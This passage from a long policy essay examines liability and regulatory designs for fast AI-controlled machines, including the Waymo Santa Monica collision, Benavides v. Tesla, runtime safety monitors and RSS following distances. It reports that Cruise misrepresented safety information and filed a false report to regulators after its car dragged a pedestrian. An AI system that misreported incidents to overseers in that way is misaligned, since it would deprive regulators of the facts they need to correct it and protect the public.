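The Tempe crash only partly supports this argument. Uber's choices contributed to the crash and prosecutors charged only the operator, but an attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

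The main reply to Elish is that operators need duties because some of their failures are choices. Selbst warns that if liability moves entirely to manufacturers, users can shed their duty of care "by buying a fancier computer". A forklift driver who knows the manufacturer will pay for every collision has less reason to look behind before reversing.

Deterrence works on decisions, such as whether to watch a television show at work. It cannot cut a person's reaction time to 0.4 seconds, and it probably does little to stop attention from fading during hours of uneventful watching. A fair law would therefore require operators to stay off the phone, report faults and stop a machine that is behaving strangely, and would make the company responsible for preventing sudden collisions.

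### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury can divide the fault between the operator and the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

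McGee could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But the victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

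Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

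The Chamber and other business groups object that the verdict expands product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. If the appeals court agrees, a manufacturer could defend a dangerous design by showing that its competitors used the same one. Courts have long been reluctant to accept this defence in negligence cases. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried radios.

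### Ten seconds without fault

The jury in *Benavides* had to divide responsibility without a statute on how to do it. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (2024), by the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman, proposes one. The law would treat the automation as a "computer driver", which would be negligent if it took less care than an attentive and unimpaired human driver would in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would pay the damages, since a computer can't own assets.

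A claimant whose car was hit by a driverless taxi at a red light would then only have to show that the taxi ran the light. In a product liability case, the claimant might need experts to find the defect in the software. *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (Koopman, 2023), given to Congress, calls such cases expensive and difficult to pursue and says product liability should be a last resort.

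*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) distinguishes four modes of operation: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. Fault is hardest to divide in supervisory mode, when the car steers and a person watches. In his summary, *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), Koopman says the rules for this mode depend on effective driver monitoring and a duty to intervene when a person would reasonably know to do so. A driver who sees the car drifting towards a cyclist must therefore act, but if the car swerves without warning, the driver has no time to recognise the need to intervene.

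The proposal also protects the driver during a takeover. When the car requests a takeover, or the driver ignores warnings to pay attention, the driver has ten seconds to regain control before the duty of care returns to them. If the car crashes after eight seconds while the driver is still putting down a book, no court can find the driver partly at fault, but a court can consider the question if the crash comes after twelve. The British immunity for users is similar but applies to criminal offences.

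Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take over from an automated car. But in *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (JURIST, 2023), Widen and Koopman themselves ask whether a reasonable driver could always do so, since the car might hand over control when nobody could recover. Ten seconds should therefore be a minimum, and the driver should still be able to argue after that time that the situation was hopeless.

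Critics doubt that automated cars need their own liability rules. In 2026, Missouri legislators considered bills that would assign liability for defects in automated vehicles and for negligent operation. The Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) called this premature and unnecessary for safety. Courts can adapt negligence law to new machines case by case, but drivers would not know how many seconds they have to intervene until those cases were decided.

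### Htin's duties for companies

Widen and Koopman write about road traffic. Htin's proposal covers AI in general and sets out duties for the companies that use it and the developers that build it.

A company that puts a person in charge of an AI system would be negligent if it had not designed the work around what people can do. It would have to train operators for both failures and normal operation. In the warehouse, this might mean testing whether supervisors notice a blocked sensor and giving them time to deal with it.

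Developers would have to show that their system is robust. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The developer and the company using the system would have to monitor it and report serious failures, including near misses. Once a database of these reports included several cases of trucks hitting people at blind corners, a developer could no longer claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

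Reporting is the most useful of Htin's measures for fast machines, because it gives courts evidence of what a company should have known months before an accident. Some of his other measures do not suit such machines. He wants certain systems to slow decisions down so that a person has to think, which is sensible for a judge passing sentence but impossible when a truck is one metre from a visitor. A person would also need more than 0.4 seconds to read a display of how uncertain the AI is.

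The protection for developers who follow a standard could be too generous. The NIST framework describes how to manage risk but contains no stopping distances. A developer could follow every step and still sell a truck that drives too fast past blind corners. The developer should at least have to show that it calculated the stopping distance for those corners.

Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, under which the manufacturer pays for harm from a defect even if it took all reasonable care. He worries that strict liability would hold developers responsible for unforeseeable harm and discourage innovation. Selbst argues that AI may reduce the number of injuries, but that when liability depends on fault, the people it still injures may lose their claims because the remaining errors are statistical certainties and no longer anyone's fault.

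### Which human driver?

A court has to imagine a human driver in the computer's place to decide whether the computer drove negligently. Regulators and companies have described this imagined driver in different ways.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, ministers must set safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act does not specify a reaction time for these drivers. British criminal law defines careless driving with a similar phrase, which covers everything a driver does, including slowing down before a danger appears. *Mind the Gaps* draws the same duty from the Highway Code, the official British guide for road users, under which drivers should anticipate what others might do.

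An annex to UN Regulation 157 models a skilled driver who, when another car cuts in, takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, 1.15 seconds in all. The regulation's formula for slower vehicles that cut in is about as demanding, since its two time allowances add up to 1.07 seconds.

Waymo compares its cars with NIEON, a model of a driver who is not impaired and always watches the conflict. No such driver exists in the human population, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*. They simulated 16 conflicts from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which another road user acted suddenly. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON prevented 10.

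The model driver enters each conflict at the same speed and in the same position as the Waymo car. This makes the comparison a fair test of reactions, but if the Waymo car is driving too fast, so is the model. Waymo (2026) says a newer model, ReD, which it developed with the Dutch university TU Delft, can also anticipate danger and avoid the conflict altogether. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025) tested this approach in three situations, none involving a pedestrian: a car braking ahead, an oncoming car straying into the lane and a car failing to yield.

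| Benchmark | Reaction to a sudden danger | Driving beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| UK careful and competent driver | No fixed time | Counts |
| Skilled driver in Regulation 157 | Starts braking after 1.15 seconds when a car cuts in | Not tested |
| Waymo's NIEON | Depends on the situation; always attentive | Copied from the Waymo car |
| Waymo's ReD | Depends on the situation; can brake, swerve or both | Can include anticipation |

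### The collision in Santa Monica

The choice of benchmark matters in a collision near a school in Santa Monica, California. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report, says she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a stopped SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour in a 25-mile-per-hour zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

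Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company's car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 miles per hour before contact. It also says that, according to a model it does not name, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. At 14 miles per hour, a car has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6. The NTSB has not published an impact speed.

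If both drivers in Waymo's comparison brake at 8 metres per second squared, the difference between 14 and 6 miles per hour comes from reacting about a quarter of a second sooner. The skilled driver in Regulation 157 would do even worse. At 17 miles per hour, a car travels 8.7 metres in the 1.15 seconds before this driver brakes, so the driver would probably have hit the girl before braking at all. However, that model describes cars cutting in on a motorway and was not designed for children near schools.

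A careful and competent driver might have been going more slowly. Over a given distance, steady braking takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed, whatever speed it starts from. Using Waymo's figures in miles per hour:

17² − 6² = 253 ≈ 15.9²

If the girl had taken the same path, a car that began braking at less than about 15.9 miles per hour would have stopped before reaching her. The Waymo would have been below that threshold if it had been going two miles per hour slower, at the speed limit that applied 40 feet earlier. A model that copies the Waymo's speed can't be used to test the effect of driving slower.

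The dispute is partly about when the danger became detectable. Waymo counts from the moment the girl stepped out, but a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time is already a sign that a child may run into the road. Obeying the 25-mile-per-hour limit does not rule out negligence. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car used "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It is also looking at how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in and around school zones. By early December 2026, neither agency appears to have published a conclusion.

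### Should a machine have to do better than a person?

A purely human standard would let manufacturers waste some of the technology's advantage. In the Chandler simulations, a manufacturer could have made its system slower and let two more potentially fatal collisions happen without performing worse than the model driver. That would be hard to defend under the Learned Hand formula, because if a car can already brake a quarter of a second sooner than an attentive person, using that ability adds almost no burden.

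Machines also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as failing to recognise a pedestrian with a bicycle. Fast reactions do not help the person hurt by such a mistake. Koopman and Widen argue that an acceptably safe automated vehicle must lower overall risk, avoid driving negligently, and avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people. A fleet that halved deaths among car occupants but killed more child pedestrians would fail their test.

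The main objection to a stricter standard is that it is hard to decide where to set it. "As well as a machine can do" could mean as well as the best car on sale, but that standard would change with each software update, and last year's cars might suddenly fall below it. A manufacturer could also respond by making its cars brake at the slightest sign of a hazard, which would cause more rear-end crashes. And if companies have to pay for injuries that no human driver would have to pay for, they may deploy fewer machines, including ones that would prevent many injuries.

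These objections count against holding every machine to the best available performance, but they do not justify limiting the comparison to human reflexes. Courts already compare surgeons with other surgeons, not with laypeople. A workable standard would require a machine to be at least as careful as a good human driver in everything it does, including slowing down near a school. It would also require the manufacturer to make the machine react faster than a human where this is possible at a reasonable cost.

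### Autonomy is no defence in California

A company might try to avoid the comparison by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law was in force when the Waymo hit the girl in Santa Monica.

AB 316 removes one defense but does not itself make anybody liable. The defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. In the warehouse example, the company could not defend itself by saying that the truck set its own speed, but it could still argue that no reasonable speed would have prevented the collision, and the visitor would have to prove otherwise.

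### Strict liability in the EU

The European Union relies less on fault. Its new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. A 1985 directive still covers older products, so two identical trucks may fall under different rules depending on when the manufacturer sold them.

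Under the new directive, an injured person must prove the damage, a defect and the causal link between them. The manufacturer can be liable even if it wasn't careless. Software, including AI, counts as a product, so the developer of a truck's driving software can be liable as well as the truck's manufacturer.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product and how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. They must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. In the case of the visitor with the broken leg, a court would decide whether people are entitled to expect a truck to pass a blind corner slowly enough to stop, which does not depend on anyone's reaction time.

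Under the defect test, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or comes onto the market later. A manufacturer therefore does not have to match the fastest-reacting car on sale, but it cannot use human reflexes as its standard either, because people may expect more from a machine built to react faster.

Some presumptions help the injured person with the evidence. A court must presume a defect if:

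- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred
- the product obviously malfunctioned during normal or foreseeable use

The second of these links liability to the Machinery Regulation. If a manufacturer breaks that Regulation by relying on a remote supervisor to avoid collisions, the injured person can use the breach to have the machine presumed defective.

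Under the directive, another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the victim, even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence. The victim must also show that a defect or causal link is likely. Htin describes this presumption more broadly, as requiring courts to presume the causal link when an AI system is too complex for the victim to explain. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

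The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can shift liability onto the operator. If a defect and another person's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. It may try to recover part of the money from the other person under national law. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the award.

The company that runs the warehouse is not normally liable under the directive unless it has substantially modified the truck, so the visitor would have to rely on national law for a claim about the speed the company chose. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful behaviour. Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the Commission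 dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025 and has no successor planned. If the truck was not defective, the visitor may therefore have to prove without that help that the company set its speed too high.

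## Which legal designs could replace last-second human intervention?

Liability law helps an injured person only after the accident, and only if they can prove their case. Legislators can also set requirements that must be met before a machine may operate near people. Many require a person to watch the AI system and step in. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human oversight as the default safeguard in current American rules on government AI, because it sounds intuitive and reassures politicians. But a person cannot step in in time when a truck hits somebody 0.4 seconds after they appear, so the law needs another design for such machines.

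### The case for and against a duty to intervene

People can cope with situations that nobody planned for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that a driver would steer around a kangaroo at night even if she had never seen one, while an algorithm can fail after a small change in its surroundings. A duty to intervene also gives employers a reason to train somebody, and it gives an injured person somebody to question. But the driver can avoid the kangaroo only if she sees it early enough to react.

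Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People mostly cannot provide the oversight required, and the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm these systems cause. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer, so an agency may be able to comply by having an employee approve the computer's results without examining them.

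Green studied decisions by officials, who often have minutes or days to think. With a fast machine, even a diligent supervisor may fail.

Part of the trouble is that "human oversight" can mean several jobs. Crootof and her co-authors, three American law professors, distinguish nine. The last column of the table applies their list to fast machines.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Must the person act before the harm? |
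|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix mistakes in particular decisions | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Yes |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | No |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | No |
| Accountability | Take legal or moral responsibility | No |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that somebody has considered them | No |
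| Warm body | Keep a job in human hands | No |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | No |

A law that requires oversight without specifying the overseer's role allows a company to appoint someone who will be held responsible for an accident but cannot prevent it. That person may still be useful, for example by explaining to visitors how the trucks behave.

Crootof and colleagues trace the mistake to the "MABA-MABA trap", regulators' assumption that a person and a machine together will combine the strengths of both. The name comes from a 1951 list of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". The combination also has failures of its own, such as a botched handover. Crootof and colleagues therefore advise regulating the whole system of person and machine. In a warehouse, a regulator would examine the alert, the screen, the supervisor's workload and the truck's brakes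 together.

As of 2023, no known law prohibited people from intervening, although one scholar had proposed such bans for cases where a person would make things worse. UN Regulation 157 already comes close to such a ban for a few seconds at a time, since it lets a car ignore steering that would cause an imminent collision.

### California's SB 833

California's SB 833 would have required human approval of AI actions regardless of how fast the machinery operated. The bill covered state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure, such as dams, power supply and transport. An employee would have had to monitor the AI system in real time and approve every plan or action before the system carried it out. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's author wanted "commonsense safeguards" because the state had no standard approach to oversight in these sectors.

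Requiring human approval can work for a system that proposes opening a dam's gates an hour from now. It is poorly suited to a driverless shuttle, which may revise its path ten times a second. If an employee takes five seconds to approve a path, the shuttle will have produced 50 newer ones by then, and the approved path may lead into somebody who has since stepped off the kerb.

The bill made an exception if prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation, in which case the agency could instead review the system's actions periodically. Approval would disrupt fast systems most, so the bill would have dropped its strictest safeguard for the machines that leave people the least time to react, without requiring any automatic protection in its place. Periodic review would not stop a shuttle that brakes too late, though it might reveal the problem afterward.

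SB 833 did not become law. A committee held the bill on 13 August 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 833*), and the legislative session has since ended (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

### What stops harmful AI systems in practice

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines how often anyone or anything stops an AI system that is doing harm. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He used 80 to develop his method, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 under fixed rules. He removed 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part and settled the models' disagreements by a procedure he had set in advance.

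In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off that worked in real time. Companies, authorities, courts and infrastructure providers were responsible for the other 209.

Many of these stops prevented only later harm. Perez counts Uber's decision to suspend testing after the Tempe crash as a stop, although the pedestrian was already dead. He also describes a security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping mall in 2016. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but he counts no stop in that case because the harm was over. The two classifications are hard to reconcile, and neither measures whether anyone intervened in time.

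Perez found 632 incidents in which a stop was possible in principle but did not exist. In 506 of them the gap was mainly legal, because nobody had the authority to require a stop that was technically available. Where the harm was physical, however, the gap was technical in 51 of 64 incidents. Eighteen of those 51 involved chatbots, such as ones that gave dangerous medical advice, and only 24 involved vehicles or robots, so this is thin evidence that machinery differs from software. It does fit the Tempe case, where the operator had the authority to stop the car.

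The 80% figure also comes from a catalogue of things that went wrong, and probably nobody reports a robot that stops just short of a worker. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. When Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five.

Perez then surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies written specifically for AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop or to be able to stop, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system while it is running. The survey left out vehicle codes and other rules for activities that existed before AI. That older body of law contains the most exact stopping rules, so the survey does not show that machinery law has equally few stopping requirements. None of the 40 documents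 fully explains when a system may start again, a gap that also matters for machinery.

Perez proposes that everyone who controls part of an AI system should be required to remain able to stop it. Authorities should be able to order an emergency stop, and they and independent evaluators should have an enforceable right to the evidence they need. Physical equipment controlled by an AI system should have a clearly marked manual control that works without the AI and can be used by anybody present. Such a control would have helped the restaurant staff who could not work out how to switch off a humanoid robot.

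However, people may not use a stop button even when they have time. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Perez accepts that a manual control protects only against dangers that somebody on the spot can interrupt, but it also depends on that person deciding to use it.

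### Four questions for each alternative

A replacement for last-second intervention must work within the available time and be affordable. A regulator must be able to test it, and someone must be accountable if it fails. Five designs meet these requirements to different degrees.

| Design | Does it work in the available time? | Can a regulator test it? | Who answers for failure? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
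| Approved operating limits | Yes, for dangers the limits exclude | Yes, if the limits are measurable | The permit holder | Fewer places and hours of use |
| Independent runtime monitor | Yes, if it measures the danger correctly | Largely, because it is simple | The manufacturer | Extra equipment and unnecessary stops |
| Cap on speed or force | Yes, for the people it was calculated for | Yes, easily | The manufacturer or the user, depending on who sets the speed | Slower work |
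| Licensed organisation | Not by itself | Partly, through records and inspections | The organisation | Staff and paperwork |
| Proof of timely intervention | Only where people pass the test | Yes, by testing ordinary users | Whoever relies on the intervention | Large trials |

### Deciding before the machine moves

A person who cannot react in half a second can still set limits on a machine in advance. An authority can make these limits permit conditions that specify where, how fast and in what weather the machine may operate. In June 2022, for example, California's utilities regulator allowed the robotaxi company Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but only on certain streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour and not in heavy rain or fog.

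The limits have to be measurable. An inspector can check whether a truck's sensors detect a test object 10 metres away, but "good visibility" leaves room for argument. The machine itself also has to detect when conditions fall outside the limits, because a supervisor may notice fog too late.

Operating limits can leave room for human judgement during the working day. Herrmann describes interventions in which a user temporarily changes a system's settings without taking control of it. A warehouse supervisor who expects visitors at three o'clock could lower the trucks' top speed in one aisle for an hour. The supervisor has plenty of time to do this, and the lower limit then applies whether or not anybody is watching.

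A permit does little to prevent failures within the limits it sets. California had lifted Cruise's restrictions on hours and areas by October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. A suspension can protect other pedestrians, and the threat of one gives a company a strong reason to be careful. But to decide whether to suspend a permit, the authority has to know what happened. The department accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, and the company later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators. A permit should therefore give the authority direct access to the machine's logs,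 much as Perez proposes for AI in general.

Permits also cause delays and reduce flexibility. If a factory needed official approval for every new robot task, it might keep an older and more dangerous machine. Individual permits make more sense for robotaxis on public streets than for a fenced robot arm, whose maker can set its limits under general product rules.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

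Something must enforce operating limits when the AI controller makes a mistake. One established method is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller does the normal work, and a simple controller can bring the machine to safety. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. Sha cited the Boeing 777 as an example, because its sophisticated flight controls had a backup based on those of the older 747.

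A driverless truck shows how the decision module works. The truck is moving at 2 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. It can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and brake at 1.5, and 0.2 seconds pass between a measurement and the start of braking. If the AI controller does the worst thing possible and accelerates, the truck travels 0.42 metres in that time and reaches 2.2 metres per second. It then needs another 1.61 metres to stop:

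0.42 m + (2.2 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 1.5 m/s²) = 2.03 m

The module must therefore apply the brakes while the obstacle is at least 2.03 metres away. An engineer can check this calculation without understanding how the AI controller chooses commands, because the calculation covers every command the controller could give.

ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard from ASTM International, turns the method into engineering practices. The first edition, in 2017, covered drones, and a 2021 edition added other aircraft. A safety monitor watches a complex function, which may use machine learning, and switches control to a recovery function when a limit is near. The developer must show that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function are highly reliable. The complex function needs less proof because the other parts limit what it can do.

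A law on ground machinery could adopt the same principle. The EU's Machinery Regulation already requires a driverless truck to perform its safety functions by itself, but it does not require a separate controller for them. A stricter rule would require the monitor to use its own software and, where possible, its own sensors. A monitor that relied only on the AI system's list of detected people would miss anyone the AI system had missed.

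If a visitor steps out one metre in front of the truck, the 2.03 metres are no longer available, and a monitor cannot make up the missing time. The monitor would have to enforce a lower speed at the corner, as if someone were always standing just around it.

Choosing the recovery action is also difficult. Pulling over is often sensible after a crash, but the Cruise car did it with a person underneath. A better rule would have kept the car in place until somebody had checked around it. Once the car had stopped, a human decision no longer had to be fast, and a remote employee or a bystander could have made it.

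The main drawback of running a monitor is false alarms. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly intervenes once in a million checks, it stops the truck about once every 28 hours of operation. Stopping that often may be tolerable in a warehouse but dangerous on a motorway.

### Slow enough for a person

Another approach is to keep the human intervention and slow the machine until it can work. Perez observes that no rule can shorten the time a train's brakes need, but that law can set speeds and distances at which the train can still stop. The same reasoning applies to the person who has to press the button. The highest permissible speed is the one at which the distance covered during the reaction and the braking just fits the distance at which the danger becomes visible:

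speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = visible distance

For a truck that brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared and can see 5 metres ahead, the results are as follows.

| Who has to react | Reaction time | Highest speed | Time to drive 100 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic brake | 0.1 s | 3.7 m/s | 27 s |
| Alert supervisor | 1.5 s | 2.2 m/s | 45 s |
| Slow supervisor, on the earlier estimate for one driver in twenty | 5.4 s | 0.9 m/s | 114 s |

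The truck would take more than four times as long if the law relied on the slow supervisor instead of the automatic brake, so a company would probably choose the brake, which is good if the brake works. A speed cap based on human reactions can therefore be the default limit for any machine whose maker has not proved that its automatic protection is reliable.

Some laws already cap the speed of delivery robots on pavements, but they don't use this calculation to set the cap. Virginia's original 2017 law allowed robots to weigh up to 50 pounds and travel at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, a robot that becomes visible 5 metres away arrives in about 1.1 seconds, which may be too soon for a pedestrian to step aside. Pennsylvania later allowed 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas and an unloaded weight of up to 550 pounds. At those limits, a robot can have about 16 times the kinetic energy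 that Virginia originally allowed, so a speed cap without a weight limit is a poor guide to how badly a collision would hurt someone.

A cap on force or energy protects people who cannot react, such as a toddler or somebody asleep on a bench. It suits small robots in public places, where bystanders have no training. It would rule out many useful machines, since a truck that carries a tonne cannot be harmless at any practical speed. For those machines, the law has to require that people be kept out of the way or that automatic braking be reliable.

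A cap on speed or force is the easiest of the five designs to enforce, because inspectors can check it with a radar gun or a force gauge. But a single limit suits few places well. A speed that is safe in an empty corridor can be dangerous outside a school, and a slow vehicle on a fast road can cause a crash.

### Licensing the organisation instead of the operator

Small commercial drones in the United States normally need a certified remote pilot who keeps the aircraft in sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond anyone's view. Under the proposal, a company would need a permit for lower-risk flights or a certificate for riskier ones. It would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility and flight coordinators to oversee the flights, none of whom would need a pilot's certificate. A delivery company with a permit could have up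 to 100 active drones.

A June 2025 executive order called for a final rule within 240 days, or by early February 2026. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the proposal for comments. The details here come from the 2025 text, which a final rule may change.

The proposal puts responsibility on the organisation that chooses the aircraft, the routes and the staffing. In support, Htin cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should rest with whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A flight coordinator who oversees many drones cannot do much about a sudden failure in one of them, but the company can buy more reliable drones or avoid flying over a playground.

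But a licence does not make anyone react faster, so the drones would have to avoid collisions mostly by themselves, using the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Some small aircraft do not broadcast their position. In much of the airspace, the proposal would give drones the right of way over these aircraft, whose pilots would then have to see the drone and turn away.

The FAA estimates in its guidance that a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to spot another aircraft, recognise a collision course and move out of the way. At 100 knots, a plane covers about 640 metres in that time, and a small drone is very hard to see from that distance. The proposal would thus remove the drone's pilot but still rely on another aircraft's pilot to react at the last second. Pilots' groups objected to this, and the FAA reopened comments on subjects including right of way.

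Licensing works best when the licence requires automatic protection and proof that the company has enough staff for problems that people have time to handle. The authority can inspect training records, near-miss reports and maintenance logs, but good records do not guarantee that a drone will avoid an aircraft. The paperwork is also a greater burden for a farmer with two drones than for a delivery company with 100. Because a licensed company can go bankrupt after a serious accident, the licence should also require insurance.

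### Proof that a person has enough time

Some human interventions work, so a law that abolished them all would remove useful protection. A better rule would let manufacturers rely on a person only after showing that ordinary people can act in time. Nuclear regulators already treat reactor operators this way. Green proposes a similar burden of proof for government algorithms. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, support any human oversight with evidence, and then obtain approval through a public, democratic review. Htin would make developers prove that their systems can be overseen.

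A machine's manufacturer would state, for each danger it expects a person to avert, how much time the person has, how long people took in tests and what share of them succeeded.

If the law required 99 in 100 users to respond in time, a manufacturer would have to test 299 people, with no failures, to show this with 95% confidence. A requirement of 95 in 100 would take 59 people, again with no failures. Each person could take only one surprise test, because people respond faster the second time. The test should come late in an ordinary shift, when attention has faded.

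A small manufacturer might find tests with 299 participants too expensive. It could share test results with manufacturers that use the same controls, or avoid the tests by not relying on human intervention. The European Commission could include this burden of proof in its pending delegated acts on machinery.

### What the proof would mean for following distance

Traffic offers a worked example of how response time changes what a machine may do. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for automated driving. One gives the smallest safe gap behind another car:

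gap = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² ÷ (2 × b) − w² ÷ (2 × B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the car behind accelerates at rate a for the t seconds it takes to respond, then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes no harder than B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

In the following example, both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), and a is 3, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared.

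| | Response in 0.1 s | Response in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the car behind begins to brake | 2.0 m | 33.4 m |
| Braking distance of the car behind | 51.5 m | 75.0 m |
| Braking distance of the car in front | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| **Required gap** | **28.5 m** | **83.4 m** |

If a manufacturer relies on a person to brake, the car would have to stay 83.4 metres behind the vehicle in front, even if that person was fully alert. If the car follows at 28.5 metres, only its automatic brakes can protect the people in front, so a regulator should test those brakes. The longer gap would reduce the number of cars a lane could carry from about 2,180 an hour to 820, assuming cars 4.5 metres long.

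More than 28 of the 83.4 metres come from assuming that the car behind accelerates hard for the whole 1.5 seconds. Few drivers do that, so the formula is cautious on this point, but it may not be cautious enough on others. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, it no longer travels 25 metres while braking, and the car behind needs a gap of 53.5 metres even with a response time of 0.1 seconds. With the same response time, the car behind needs 80 metres if an icy road limits its braking to 2 metres per second squared while the car in front still has good grip.

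Koopman and two co-authors pointed out in 2019 that slopes, curves and road surfaces change how hard a car can brake, and that a car may not know how much grip it or the car in front has. The formula also depends on the car detecting the vehicle ahead. If another driver cuts into the gap, RSS requires the car to respond properly but cannot guarantee that it will avoid a crash.

RSS also defines when an automated car is to blame, and a company that sells driving systems wrote the definition. A car can follow every rule in the model and still hit somebody because another road user behaved in a way that counts as unreasonable under the model. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, sets out which assumptions about other road users such models should include, but it does not prescribe their values.

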